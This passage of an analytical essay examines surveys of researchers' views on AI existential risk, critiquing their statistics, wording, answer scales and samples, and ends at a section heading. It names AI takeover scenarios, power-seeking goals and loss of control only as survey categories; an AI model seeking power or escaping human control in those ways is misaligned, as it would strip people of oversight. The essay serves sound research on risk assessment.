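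A graduate student who commented on the survey post was already working on a project that treated the parts of a scenario separately. In *AI Alternative Futures*, a call for participants posted on 27 April 2022, the student proposed using general morphological analysis, a method developed by the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky. The analyst divides a problem into dimensions, lists a few possible conditions for each, and examines the combinations that don't contradict themselves. Participants would rate the individual conditions, and software would assemble the ratings into scenarios.

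The resulting study was *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), of the US National Intelligence University. It has 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, how widely advanced AI spreads, the main technical risk, the behaviour of competing countries and the strength of regulation. Speed, spread and technical risk correspond roughly to the questions Clarke and Martin used to sort their stories. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions, but their printed calculation uses 46, with four in each of four dimensions and three in each of the other ten.

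They recruited from university groups that study AI risk, companies with AI safety teams, existential-risk organisations, online alignment forums and conferences. They received 79 sets of answers on how likely the conditions were and 42 on how much impact each would have. Because they recruited partly through open forums, there is no response rate to compare with the 2020 survey's 56 per cent. They acknowledged a strong Western bias in the sample.

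These were the average ratings for speed and spread:

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, uncontrolled takeoff | 55% | 0.60 |
| Moderate, competitive takeoff | 55% | 0.50 |
| Fast takeoff | 45% | 0.88 |
| Slow takeoff | 33% | 0.20 |
| Multipolar: several leading companies in different countries | 66% | 0.56 |
| Decentralised: widely available | 49% | 0.40 |
| Centralised: one laboratory or government programme | 38% | 0.75 |

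The separate questions give information that the 2020 survey could not. Respondents rated a single centralised project lowest of the three ways AI might spread, and a fast takeoff below both moderate ones, so they seem to have doubted both parts of the classic story. They did not have the same doubts about AI systems' goals, rating power-seeking at 65 per cent for likelihood, which was higher than Kilian and colleagues had expected, and 0.84 for impact.

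They took the low scores for fast takeoff and centralisation as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the standard argument. This reading fits the criticism that Garfinkel and others had published, but the study surveyed researchers only once, so it can't show that anyone had changed their mind.

### The new difficulties

Respondents rated each condition separately, from highly unlikely to highly likely, so the ratings did not have to total 100 per cent. The four takeoff ratings add up to 188 per cent, and the three for spread add up to 153 per cent. The 45 per cent for a fast takeoff is therefore not a probability in the sense of the 2020 survey. Dividing it by 188 per cent gives about 24 per cent, but this assumes that people overrated every speed by the same proportion.

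Kilian and colleagues also didn't ask respondents to assume a catastrophe, so their question about how likely a fast takeoff was included one that goes well. Even if 45 per cent were a true probability, the share of catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff could be different. If a catastrophe were twice as likely after a fast takeoff as after any other kind, that share would be about 62 per cent.

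The most serious problem is how the study recombined the conditions. It scored each pair by averaging the ratings of its two parts. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 51 per cent and a competitive takeoff 55 per cent, so the pair received 53 per cent. But a pair can't be more likely than its less likely part, so the figure should be at most 51 per cent, and if the two were independent it would be 28 per cent. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, another version of the call for participants, mentions that conditional probabilities could replace the averages, but the published study kept the averages.

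It also averaged answers across all respondents before combining them, which hides who believed what. Averaging Ana's and Ben's answers gives 52.5 per cent for a sudden rise, 52.5 per cent for a single system and 50 per cent for hostile goals. Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent, although both think the right answer is 10 per cent.

After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, Kilian and colleagues had 1,120 left. An algorithm grouped these by similarity of scores, and the researchers wrote four futures from the groups. The one closest to the classic story, "Emergence", has a fast, centralised takeoff during an arms race, starting in a non-Western state within twenty years. But conditions can end up in the same future because respondents found them all unlikely and alarming, even if none makes the others more likely. This is less of a fault if the aim is to think up futures that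 nobody has considered, which was the project's purpose according to its call for participants. Grouping by score also means that nobody estimated the likelihoods attached to the four futures.

The conditions also bundle separate ideas into single options. In the fast takeoff, AI improves itself from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, so someone who expects a sudden jump from a new training method, without self-improvement, has no clear option to choose. The competitive takeoff combines moderate speed with an active race for advantage, and the slow one allows for a collapse in AI investment. The published definition of "greater than 50 years" puts the arrival of advanced AI "before 2040", which seems to be a copying error from the option for less than 20 years.

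In a comment under *AI Alternative Futures*, the student called the survey "rather ambiguous" and the experience "a Ph.D. on what NOT to do with surveys". The questions about impact were especially hard to judge, which may explain why only about half as many people answered them.

The separate questions were also quick to answer, perhaps too quick. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk* asked participants to rate the likelihood and impact of 43 conditions and told them that this usually took less than ten minutes, or about seven seconds per rating. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, by contrast, required participants to have already spent an hour thinking about each scenario.

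A repeat of the 2020 survey could use a short series of questions instead. Respondents would assume a catastrophe and estimate the probability that capabilities rose suddenly. They would then estimate the probability that one system took over, once assuming a sudden rise and once assuming a gradual one. Finally, they would estimate the probability of hostile goals in each of the four resulting cases. An analyst could use these seven answers to calculate each respondent's probabilities for all eight combinations before averaging across respondents. However, the number of questions grows quickly as the categories become more detailed. The four speeds, three kinds of spread and three technical risks that Kilian and colleagues used would require 35 answers from each respondent, so the designer would still have to decide which distinctions are worth asking about.

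## Reading the survey's spread of probabilities

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett published summary figures from their 75 responses, but not the individual answers. The table lists the main figures from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. All the probabilities are conditional on an existential catastrophe due to AI having happened.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median answer | 10–12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, 20% for "other scenarios" |
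| Mean answer | 15–18% for each of the five, 25% for "other scenarios" |
| Mean absolute deviation | 9–18 points across the six options, 13 for "Superintelligence" |
| Interquartile range | 15–31 points across the six options, 15 for "Superintelligence" (from 5% to 20%) |
| Highest answers | At least one of 70% or more for every scenario |
| Respondents who gave 10% or less | 96% did so for at least one scenario, 89% for at least two, 64% for at least three |
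| Respondents who gave 5% or less | 77% did so for at least one scenario, 51% for at least two |
| Median confidence | 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 |
| Respondents who had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" | 69% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, and the interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up that ranking. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the answers from their mean.

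The means are higher than the medians because some people gave very high answers. Martin later reported a mean of 16 per cent for "Superintelligence". A quarter of the answers were 5 per cent or less, half were 12.5 or less and three quarters were 20 or less, so the top quarter must have averaged at least about 26 per cent. The option with the widest spread had an interquartile range of 31 points. Since answers can't be below zero, a quarter of the people who rated it must have given it 31 per cent or more.

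### Even averages from uneven people

The group's average probabilities were spread fairly evenly over the scenarios, but individual researchers did not think the scenarios were about equally likely. In a summary posted under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Rohin Shah wrote that the scenarios came out roughly equally likely "even though individual researchers were opinionated".

The panels below show how both can happen, using six imaginary people who each divide 100 per cent among the six options. In the last two panels, each person has a different favourite.

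| Panel | Each person's answers | Mean for every option | Median | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 16.7% for every option | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 points |
| Leaning | 50% for the favourite, 10% for each of the others | 16.7% | 10% | 11 points |
| Opposed camps | 100% for the favourite, nothing for the others | 16.7% | 0% | 28 points |

These panels have the same means, but everyone in the first agrees that the scenarios are equally likely, while each person in the third is certain of a different scenario, so at least five of the six are wrong.

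Carlier, Clarke and Schuett used the third panel as a benchmark for their own figures. For any one option, one person answers 100, which is 83.3 points from the mean of 16.7. The other five answer zero, and each is 16.7 points from the mean, which adds another 83.3. Dividing the total of 166.7 by six people gives an average distance from the mean of about 28 points.

On that scale, the 13 points for "Superintelligence" is a little under half of full polarisation. The 28-point benchmark fits "other scenarios" less well, because the maximum deviation depends on the mean. If a quarter of respondents had given that option 100 per cent and the rest nothing, its mean would be 25 per cent, as in the survey, and its mean absolute deviation would be 37.5 points. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett didn't say which option had the deviation of 18 points. If it was "other scenarios", 18 points is about half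 of the 37.5-point maximum, though comparing it with 28 would suggest nearly two thirds.

The leaning panel comes closest to the survey, with a median of 10 per cent, a mean in the right range and a deviation of 11 points. But five of its six people give the same answer for each option, so its interquartile range is zero. The real respondents also differed about the scenarios they didn't favour.

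### What the headline percentages are worth

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered the 96, 89 and 64 per cent figures as evidence of disagreement, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. They measure how unevenly each person spread the probability across the six options, and people who agree can spread it unevenly in the same way. Suppose someone gives the options 30, 20, 15, 15, 10 and 10 per cent. This is a mild preference, with the favourite only three times as likely as the least likely options, but it already puts two options at 10 per cent or below. Answers of 30, 25, 15, 10, 10 and 10 put three there. If all 75 researchers had given the same one of these two sets of answers, in the same order, the survey would have reported 100 per cent instead of 89, despite their complete agreement.

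Another test is to compare the survey's results with those expected from pure guesswork, as the next table does. Guesswork here means that each respondent divides 100 per cent among the six options at random, with every possible division equally likely.

| | Random division | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less for at least one option | 99% | 96% |
| 10% or less for at least two | 86% | 89% |
| 10% or less for at least three | 48% | 64% |
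| 5% or less for at least one | 83% | 77% |
| 5% or less for at least two | 42% | 51% |
| Quarter point, median and three-quarter point for one option | 6%, 13%, 24% | 5%, 10–12.5%, 20% ("Superintelligence") |
| Mean absolute deviation for one option | 11 points | 13 points ("Superintelligence") |
| Answers of 70% or more | About one in the whole survey | At least five |

Most of the rows have similar figures. Researchers who guessed could produce such figures, but so could researchers with firm and differing views, so most of the figures can't be used to distinguish considered disagreement from noise.

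The last row is the exception. Nobody can consistently give 70 per cent to two scenarios, so the answers that high for each of the five named scenarios must have come from at least five people. If 75 respondents had divided their probabilities at random, only about one such answer would be expected. At least a few researchers therefore held strong views, and they differed on which scenario was most likely. The share who gave three options 10 per cent or less is also clearly higher than random division would produce, which suggests that many people concentrated their probability on two or three scenarios.

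The best way to check how much of the spread reflected real disagreement would have been to ask the same people again a few weeks later, since guesses would change much more than considered views. There was no second round, so although the respondents did disagree, the size of their disagreement is uncertain.

### Confidence, correlations and changes of mind

Respondents reported low certainty in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

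Someone rolling a die can be completely confident that each face has a one in six chance, yet have no idea which will come up. A researcher who spread the probability evenly over the survey's six options might have concluded that they were equally likely, or might have had no opinion. The confidence rating helps to distinguish these cases, but respondents gave one rating for a whole set of answers, so someone who had thought hard about war and very little about misuse could not record the difference.

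A commenter asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke posted the correlation coefficient for each pair of scenarios and found only weak correlations between some of them. He added that the correlations might have been stronger if respondents had been allowed to rate scenarios they had considered for less than an hour.

Weak correlations between the answers don't rule out a field divided into six camps. Six answers that have to total 100 constrain each other, because a high answer for one leaves less for the others. If the answers vary by similar amounts, the correlation between two options averages −0.2 whatever people believe. The six opposed camps in the toy panel produce exactly −0.2 for every pair.

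The correlations between the probabilities respondents gave to different scenarios were weak, which is good evidence against a split between researchers who fear AI systems and researchers who fear what people will do with them. Suppose half the respondents gave a third of the probability to each of the three takeover scenarios, and the other half gave a third each to war, misuse and "other scenarios". Every option would average 16.7 per cent, but the correlation would be +1 between options favoured by the same half and −1 between options favoured by different halves.

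Respondents' jobs explained little of the spread either. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which draws on the unpublished full paper, reports that people in government and policy tended to worry slightly more about war and misuse, while technical people tended to worry slightly more about AI systems that pursue the wrong objective. It estimates the difference from graphs as around 10 per cent against 15. This five-point gap is small compared with the mean absolute deviations of 9 to 18, so two researchers in the same line of work could easily disagree more than the average technical researcher and the average policy researcher.

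The survey found that 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, but not by how much. The figure also depends on respondents' memories and on when each of them started.

The conditional probability a researcher gives a scenario can fall even if they think the scenario is as likely as before. Suppose a researcher put the total chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 per cent, with 3 percentage points of that from a single superintelligence, giving that scenario a conditional probability of 60 per cent. The researcher then reads about war, misuse and gradual loss of control, and raises the total to 15 per cent while leaving the 3 points unchanged. The conditional probability falls to 20 per cent. This probably happened to many people, because almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before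 the results came out.

A survey could avoid this problem by asking how convincing each scenario is on its own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a later survey with this aim, which measures how convincing experts find various "threat models" (risk scenarios).

### Totals that don't come to 100

The medians of the six options add up to somewhere between 72.5 and 80 per cent, rather than 100, because medians need not add up to the median of the total. For the same reason, the median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50 per cent together, although each scenario had a median of only 10 to 12.5 per cent.

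Three invented respondents are enough to reproduce this:

| | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 of *What failure looks like* | Part 1 of *What failure looks like* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Second respondent | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Third respondent | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

All three think takeover accounts for half of the danger, but each considers a different takeover scenario most likely. The medians leave out the high estimates they give to those scenarios. One commenter entered the survey's six medians in a database of existential-risk estimates. Each entry is accurate on its own, but summing the takeover entries would give 30-odd per cent and badly understate how much respondents worried about takeover.

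If everyone answers every question and each person's answers total 100 per cent, the six means must also total 100, but the published means total more. In a comment under his and Clarke's classification of the scenarios, Martin gave means of 16 per cent for "Superintelligence", 16 for part 2 of *What failure looks like* and 18 for part 1. The lowest of the five published means is 15 per cent, so it must be for either war or misuse, and the mean for the other is between 15 and 18. With 25 per cent for "other scenarios", the total is between 105 and 108 per cent. Rounding six figures to the nearest whole number can account for at most 3 points of the excess.

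Martin also summarised the results as 49 per cent for the three takeover scenarios, 26 for war and misuse, and 25 for everything else. These total 100, but war and misuse had means of at least 15 per cent each, so together they should come to at least 30. Martin may have got 26 by subtracting 49 and 25 from 100. The separate means for the takeover scenarios add up to 50, and he attributed the difference from 49 to adding each person's answers before averaging. The order of these steps makes no difference if the same people answered all three questions, and rounding is enough to explain a one-point gap.

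The surplus most likely arose because people skipped questions, as the one-hour rule required. For example, if there were only two options and two respondents, one might give war 100 per cent and leave misuse blank, while the other gave each 50. Averaging only the answers given would put war at 75 per cent and misuse at 50, for a total of 125. The median of 12.5 per cent is weak evidence that some people did skip. It looks like the midpoint between answers of 10 and 15, which can be the median only if an even number of people answered, and the survey had 75 respondents, an odd number.

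Skipping may not be the whole explanation. Respondents chose each probability from a list instead of typing it in, and six such choices can easily total 105 or 110 percent.

Scaling the means down so that they sum to 100 per cent gives takeover 46 to 48 per cent, war and misuse combined 29 to 31, and "other scenarios" 23 or 24. This correction is rough, because it assumes that skipping inflated every mean by the same proportion. It still suggests that Martin's summary understated the probability respondents gave to war and misuse by 3 to 5 percentage points.

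The share for takeover is probably too low in any version. Martin read respondents' descriptions of their "other scenarios" and found that at least a few were explicitly variations on the three takeover options. He concluded that the stories in the classification covered between 50 and 75 per cent of the total, probably closer to 50. "Other scenarios" also combined different fears, most of which had no public write-up, so its median of 20 per cent doesn't show that respondents thought any single unlisted scenario was more likely than the listed ones.

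### A larger panel in 2025

The MIT FutureTech survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks produced a similar pattern on a different question. Its researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts picked the three risks they were most concerned would cause harm over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent of experts), power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), loss of consensus reality (21.6) and dangerous capabilities (21.6). The researchers called this "dispersion rather than consensus".

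If every expert had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent of them on average. The most popular risk got just over twice that. This is too large to attribute to chance, since the top risk in a random vote would rarely exceed about 19 per cent in a panel of this size. The experts shared some priorities, but nearly three quarters of them left the most popular risk out of their top three. Second and fifth place are less than two percentage points apart, so the order of those four risks means little.

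Some of the spread comes from how the list divides the options. The researchers acknowledged that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If the two were one category, between 27 and 48 per cent of experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had picked both. The 2020 survey similarly splits takeover into three options, which look unremarkable individually but together account for about half of the probability.

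The spread in the Delphi study is harder to blame on misunderstood questions, because the experts had seen one another's reasons. They could also agree on other questions, including some about who is vulnerable. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent reached consensus, which the researchers defined as at least 90 per cent of answers within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. However, the rounds may have changed fewer minds than they could have, because the form came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which took no effort to keep.

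The study's rankings also depended heavily on the form of the question. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when experts named their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated severity on a scale from 1 to 5. This may be partly because they rated severity only in their own areas, a limit that didn't apply when they named their top concerns.

On the severity scale, the five highest averages were almost tied, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49. As in 2020, the averages were close even though individuals disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, as did weapons and cyberattacks, but experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 16.6 per cent for the first and 21.0 per cent for the second. The margins of error on those two figures overlap, so the difference is uncertain.

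## How the choice of respondents and wording changes the numbers

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked their respondents in August 2020 how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was in the first place. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked people at many of the same organisations two similar questions. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists these as the only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts known to AI Impacts. Bensinger's respondents gave much higher probabilities, although his questions covered fewer kinds of catastrophe.

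### Two surveys of nearly the same people

Bensinger invited about 117 people and received 44 replies, a response rate of 38 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the 2020 survey. Both surveys went to people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy.

| | August 2020 | May 2021, research question | May 2021, misalignment question |
|---|---|---|---|
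| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | The future is drastically less valuable than it could have been | The same |
| Cause | Any choice about developing, deploying or governing AI that humanity could have made differently | Too little technical AI safety research | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | About 30% | About 40% |

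The answers in 2020 ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate for a catastrophe within 50 years was 5 per cent, and the mean was 12 per cent. When respondents imagined a world in which people concerned about the long-term future put no further work or money into AI safety and governance, the median rose to 25 per cent and the mean to 32 per cent. They were judging the value of their own field here, so they may have overestimated it.

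The 2020 question also covers catastrophes in which AI does exactly what its operators want, such as most wars and most deliberate misuse, which the misalignment question leaves out. Two groups with the same views should therefore have given the misalignment question the lower number. The median respondent in 2020 assigned half of the risk to the three takeover scenarios. Half of the 23 per cent mean gives about 12 per cent for takeover, whereas Bensinger's respondents averaged 40 per cent on the misalignment question. The 12 per cent estimate is rough, because people who expected a catastrophe may also have assigned more of the risk to takeover.

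The result surprised people who knew the field. Bensinger published his method in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* about six days before he published the answers, so that readers could guess the results. Five of the six people who predicted the median for the research question guessed too low. Clarke predicted 5 per cent for both medians.

### Looking for the cause of the gap

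Chance is a poor explanation for the 17-point gap between the two surveys' means, even with samples this small. If everyone had answered either 0 or 100 per cent, the widest spread those means allow, a gap that large would still arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The real answers were less extreme, so the actual probability is lower.

The share of MIRI staff explains some of the gap. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. MIRI's researchers are known for their pessimism, and those five averaged 80 per cent on the misalignment question. But removing them lowers the overall mean only from 40 to about 35 per cent.

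More MIRI staff may have replied without giving an affiliation. Respondents who left that field blank averaged 45 per cent, while those who named an organisation other than MIRI averaged 28. About five of the seventeen blank replies would have to come from typical MIRI staff to account for the difference. In that case, about ten of the seventeen MIRI staff who received the survey answered it, compared with about a third of everyone else. This is possible, but the 28 per cent average for respondents from other organisations is also higher than the 2020 mean for a broader question.

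Bensinger's 2021 survey also went to people at OpenAI and DeepMind, while the 2020 survey went to more policy groups and to several organisations whose main concern was not advanced AI. The respondents from OpenAI lowered the 2021 average, because they averaged about 21 per cent, well below the rest. Nobody gave DeepMind as an affiliation.

Bensinger suspected that the 2020 survey's answer scale had lowered its estimates. His respondents typed in a number, whereas those in 2020 picked from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90. Such a list can lead respondents to think that low answers are normal. The list also began at 0.0001 per cent, and Bensinger had to scroll down three pages to reach 65 or 80 per cent.

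The list had 33 options, though, and the middle one was 20 per cent. If respondents had taken the middle as typical and shifted towards it, a group whose unprompted median was 30 per cent would have ended up between 20 and 30, not at 10. The list could still have lowered the median if people read from the top and stopped at the first number that seemed acceptable. Bensinger doubted that the order mattered much, and nobody tested it by giving some respondents a blank box.

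Respondents may also have reacted to Bensinger. He had recently argued in an online discussion that an analysis gave too little probability to a class of AI risks, and he acknowledged that this could have anchored people who followed the discussion, or made them want to agree with him. He removed names from the replies before publishing them, so at least some respondents knew he would see who had given which answers. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled pressure in the opposite direction, and felt odd giving 65 per cent to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10, but gave the honest figure anyway.

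Even if respondents were trying to please Bensinger, their answers fell short of his prediction. He had expected at least 80 per cent of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind to assign a probability above 10 per cent to a claim close to his research question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations, 11 (58 per cent) did. If the true share were 80 per cent, a random sample of 19 would include 11 or fewer such researchers about one time in forty. Among technical safety researchers alone, 10 of 15 did, and a result that low would occur about one time in six under the same assumption. Bensinger had formed the prediction in 2017, and thought the field had probably changed since then but also that he should have hedged more.

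### What people thought they were answering

The phrase "drastically less" was also open to interpretation. Bensinger would have counted the loss of 10 per cent of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term only when most of the potential is lost. Under Bensinger's reading, a flourishing civilisation that could have been a fifth better still counts as a failure, which makes high answers easier to give. Bensinger replied that the threshold hardly matters to someone who expects a failure with advanced AI to destroy 98 per cent of the value. He also said that no respondent had raised the point, though one had found the phrase confusing because it might describe either a great future that fell short or the end of the world, and had answered 20 per cent as a compromise.

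Several respondents worked out what they would have said under a different reading.

| What was unclear | Answer given | Answer on the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the misalignment question covers futures in which nobody builds advanced AI | 50% | About 15% |
| Whether AI that defies its operators counts even when this does no harm to the future | 56% | 38% |
| Whether a disaster counts as unintended if the people deploying the AI did not care | 96% | About 85% |
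| Whether the researchers in the research question build the AI themselves or only hand over a blueprint | 15% | About 30% |

Each of these changes is within one person's answer, so differences between groups can't explain them. One ambiguous phrase could move an estimate by 35 points. But if the three people in the upper rows had all used the other reading, the mean for the misalignment question would have fallen by only 1.5 points. The gap would close only if many more respondents had read the question broadly without saying so.

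The 2020 wording was not much clearer, since its definition of an existential catastrophe also relied on the word "drastic". One of the survey's authors thought the two definitions were close enough not to change their own answer, but suspected that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than a future that falls drastically short, and that some people had taken the term to mean only extinction.

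The roughly 73 people who didn't reply to Bensinger's survey would have had to average about 13 per cent on the misalignment question to bring the mean down to 23 per cent. This is plausible if the people who worry most were the most likely to reply. But their answers couldn't have brought the mean down to the 12 per cent that the 2020 results imply, because it would have been 15 per cent even if all 73 had answered zero.

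No single explanation is enough, because the two surveys differed in their respondents, wording, answer scale and organisers, and the effects of these differences cannot be completely separated.

### Random assignment

Survey designers can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. AI Impacts does this in its large surveys of people who publish AI research, most of whom do not work on safety. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Each received one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median for each version was 5 or 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

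The version that asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI had a median of 10 per cent, while the general version, which covered any way that AI advances might cause the same outcome, had a median of 5 per cent. The narrower question again got the higher answer, but this time respondents were randomly assigned to a version. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The same effect may have raised the answers to Bensinger's misalignment question, which also named a cause, though the gap he found was much larger than 5 percentage points.

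The *FAQ* also describes how AI Impacts tried to keep worried people from dominating the sample, by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and by paying respondents. Only 15 per cent replied. But people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else, so that median can't be the result of worried people replying in greater numbers. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average and gave higher risks, which biased the results towards lower risk.

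Respondents can give a probability of extinction without saying which scenario they have in mind. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her reply justifies the question, but comparing takeover scenarios also requires knowing the mechanism.

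### AI experts outside the safety field

Severin Field asked a wider group of AI experts about the ideas behind the scenarios. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, he reports answers from 111 people, about 10 per cent of those he emailed. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers.

Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary in which safety researchers tell their stories. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as survival and resources. It is the reason Christiano gave for expecting influence-seeking systems. Only 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had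 heard of it at all, which makes the experts look less informed than they were.)

Respondents who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety.

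Field's results show how much an average depends on who is in the sample. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.27 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry respondents 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57. A sample split equally between academics and safety researchers would average about 2.4, which would change the overall result from mild agreement to mild disagreement.

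To find out which arguments were convincing, Field gave each person one of four passages at random and asked how plausible it was. Three were by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated Russell's the most plausible, but no passage had a statistically significant effect on their opinions. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect.

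The ratings provide little information about takeover scenarios in any case, because the passages differ in author, style and date as well as in argument. A reader may trust Russell, for example, because he wrote a leading textbook. To compare two of the stories that Clarke and Martin sorted, a researcher would need versions of the same length and style, without a famous name attached. Some of Field's respondents did have views on specific scenarios. One wrote that the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI, when slow damage to society was the more likely source. Field published a selection of such remarks but no count of them.

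### An open question

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers without giving them any scenarios. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey, which the team believes is the largest of its kind. The team wanted to know whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected what researchers think. It ran the survey in summer 2024, according to its first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

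One question was "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use came up in 10.6 per cent of them, misuse in 9.9, misinformation in 8.8 and jobs in 7.1. Existential risk came up in 3.4 per cent, and Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalypse.

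Answers to an open question are good evidence of what comes to researchers' minds first, but not of how likely they think a catastrophe is. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Open questions also make every concern look rare. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when AI researchers chose from a list, apparently in the same UCL survey, 77 per cent named misinformation and fake news among their top concerns, nearly nine times the share who raised it unprompted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that put an open question to about 1,500 British adults in 2024, also values the format as a way to learn how people spontaneously perceive risk.

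The choice of categories also affects the numbers. Karanam's table has separate entries for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0). The example for disempowerment is a worry that humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to part 1 of *What failure looks like*. The percentages in the table add up to about 137, so some answers must appear under more than one heading. Depending on the overlap, between 4 and 10.4 per cent of the answers fall under at least one of these four headings. At 10.4 per cent, the group would be as common as malicious use.

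AI Impacts criticised the UCL survey for its 4 per cent response rate, for not explaining how it chose whom to invite, and for leaving out a fifth of the completed forms. AI Impacts runs the main rival survey, so it has an interest in the comparison, but a low response rate does make it harder to know whom the answers represent. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the same researchers could give a median risk of 5 per cent even if few of them mention the topic first.

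### 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, kept the wording fixed and changed the respondents. In November 2026 he put the general version of the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and nine tenths of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The researchers' median was 5 per cent, and the middle nine tenths of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

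Kauk also asked the models for the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88 per cent of the answers, and 221 of the 241 models gave this answer in most of their runs. Competitive pressure accounted for 10 per cent, organisational failures for 1 per cent and malicious use for almost none. Much of this apparent agreement, which was missing among researchers in 2020, may come from the form of the question.

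The models had to choose one of four causes, with no "other" option. The description of "rogue AI" included systems that push flawed objectives to extremes, seek power or deceive people, so it covered the single superintelligence and both parts of *What failure looks like*. If Carlier, Clarke and Schuett had merged those three into one option and asked for a single choice, probably at least half of their respondents would have picked it, even if they disagreed about which takeover to expect. The Production Web could instead fit the competitive pressure option, whose description mentioned companies that automate human labour and become dependent on AI.

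The 88 per cent can't be compared with a human figure, because the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered only the question about probability. The 241 models' answers also aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. Of their explanations, 18 per cent mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect what people have written, as altered by the way companies train their models. Adding another hundred models would make the percentages more precise without adding much evidence about which scenario is likely.

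## What the disagreement means for choosing research priorities

Readers of the 2020 scenario survey took it as a reason to do more scenario research, to distrust overall estimates of AI risk, and to treat several fields of work as about equally important. How well the survey supports each conclusion depends partly on why the respondents disagreed.

### Why the answers differed

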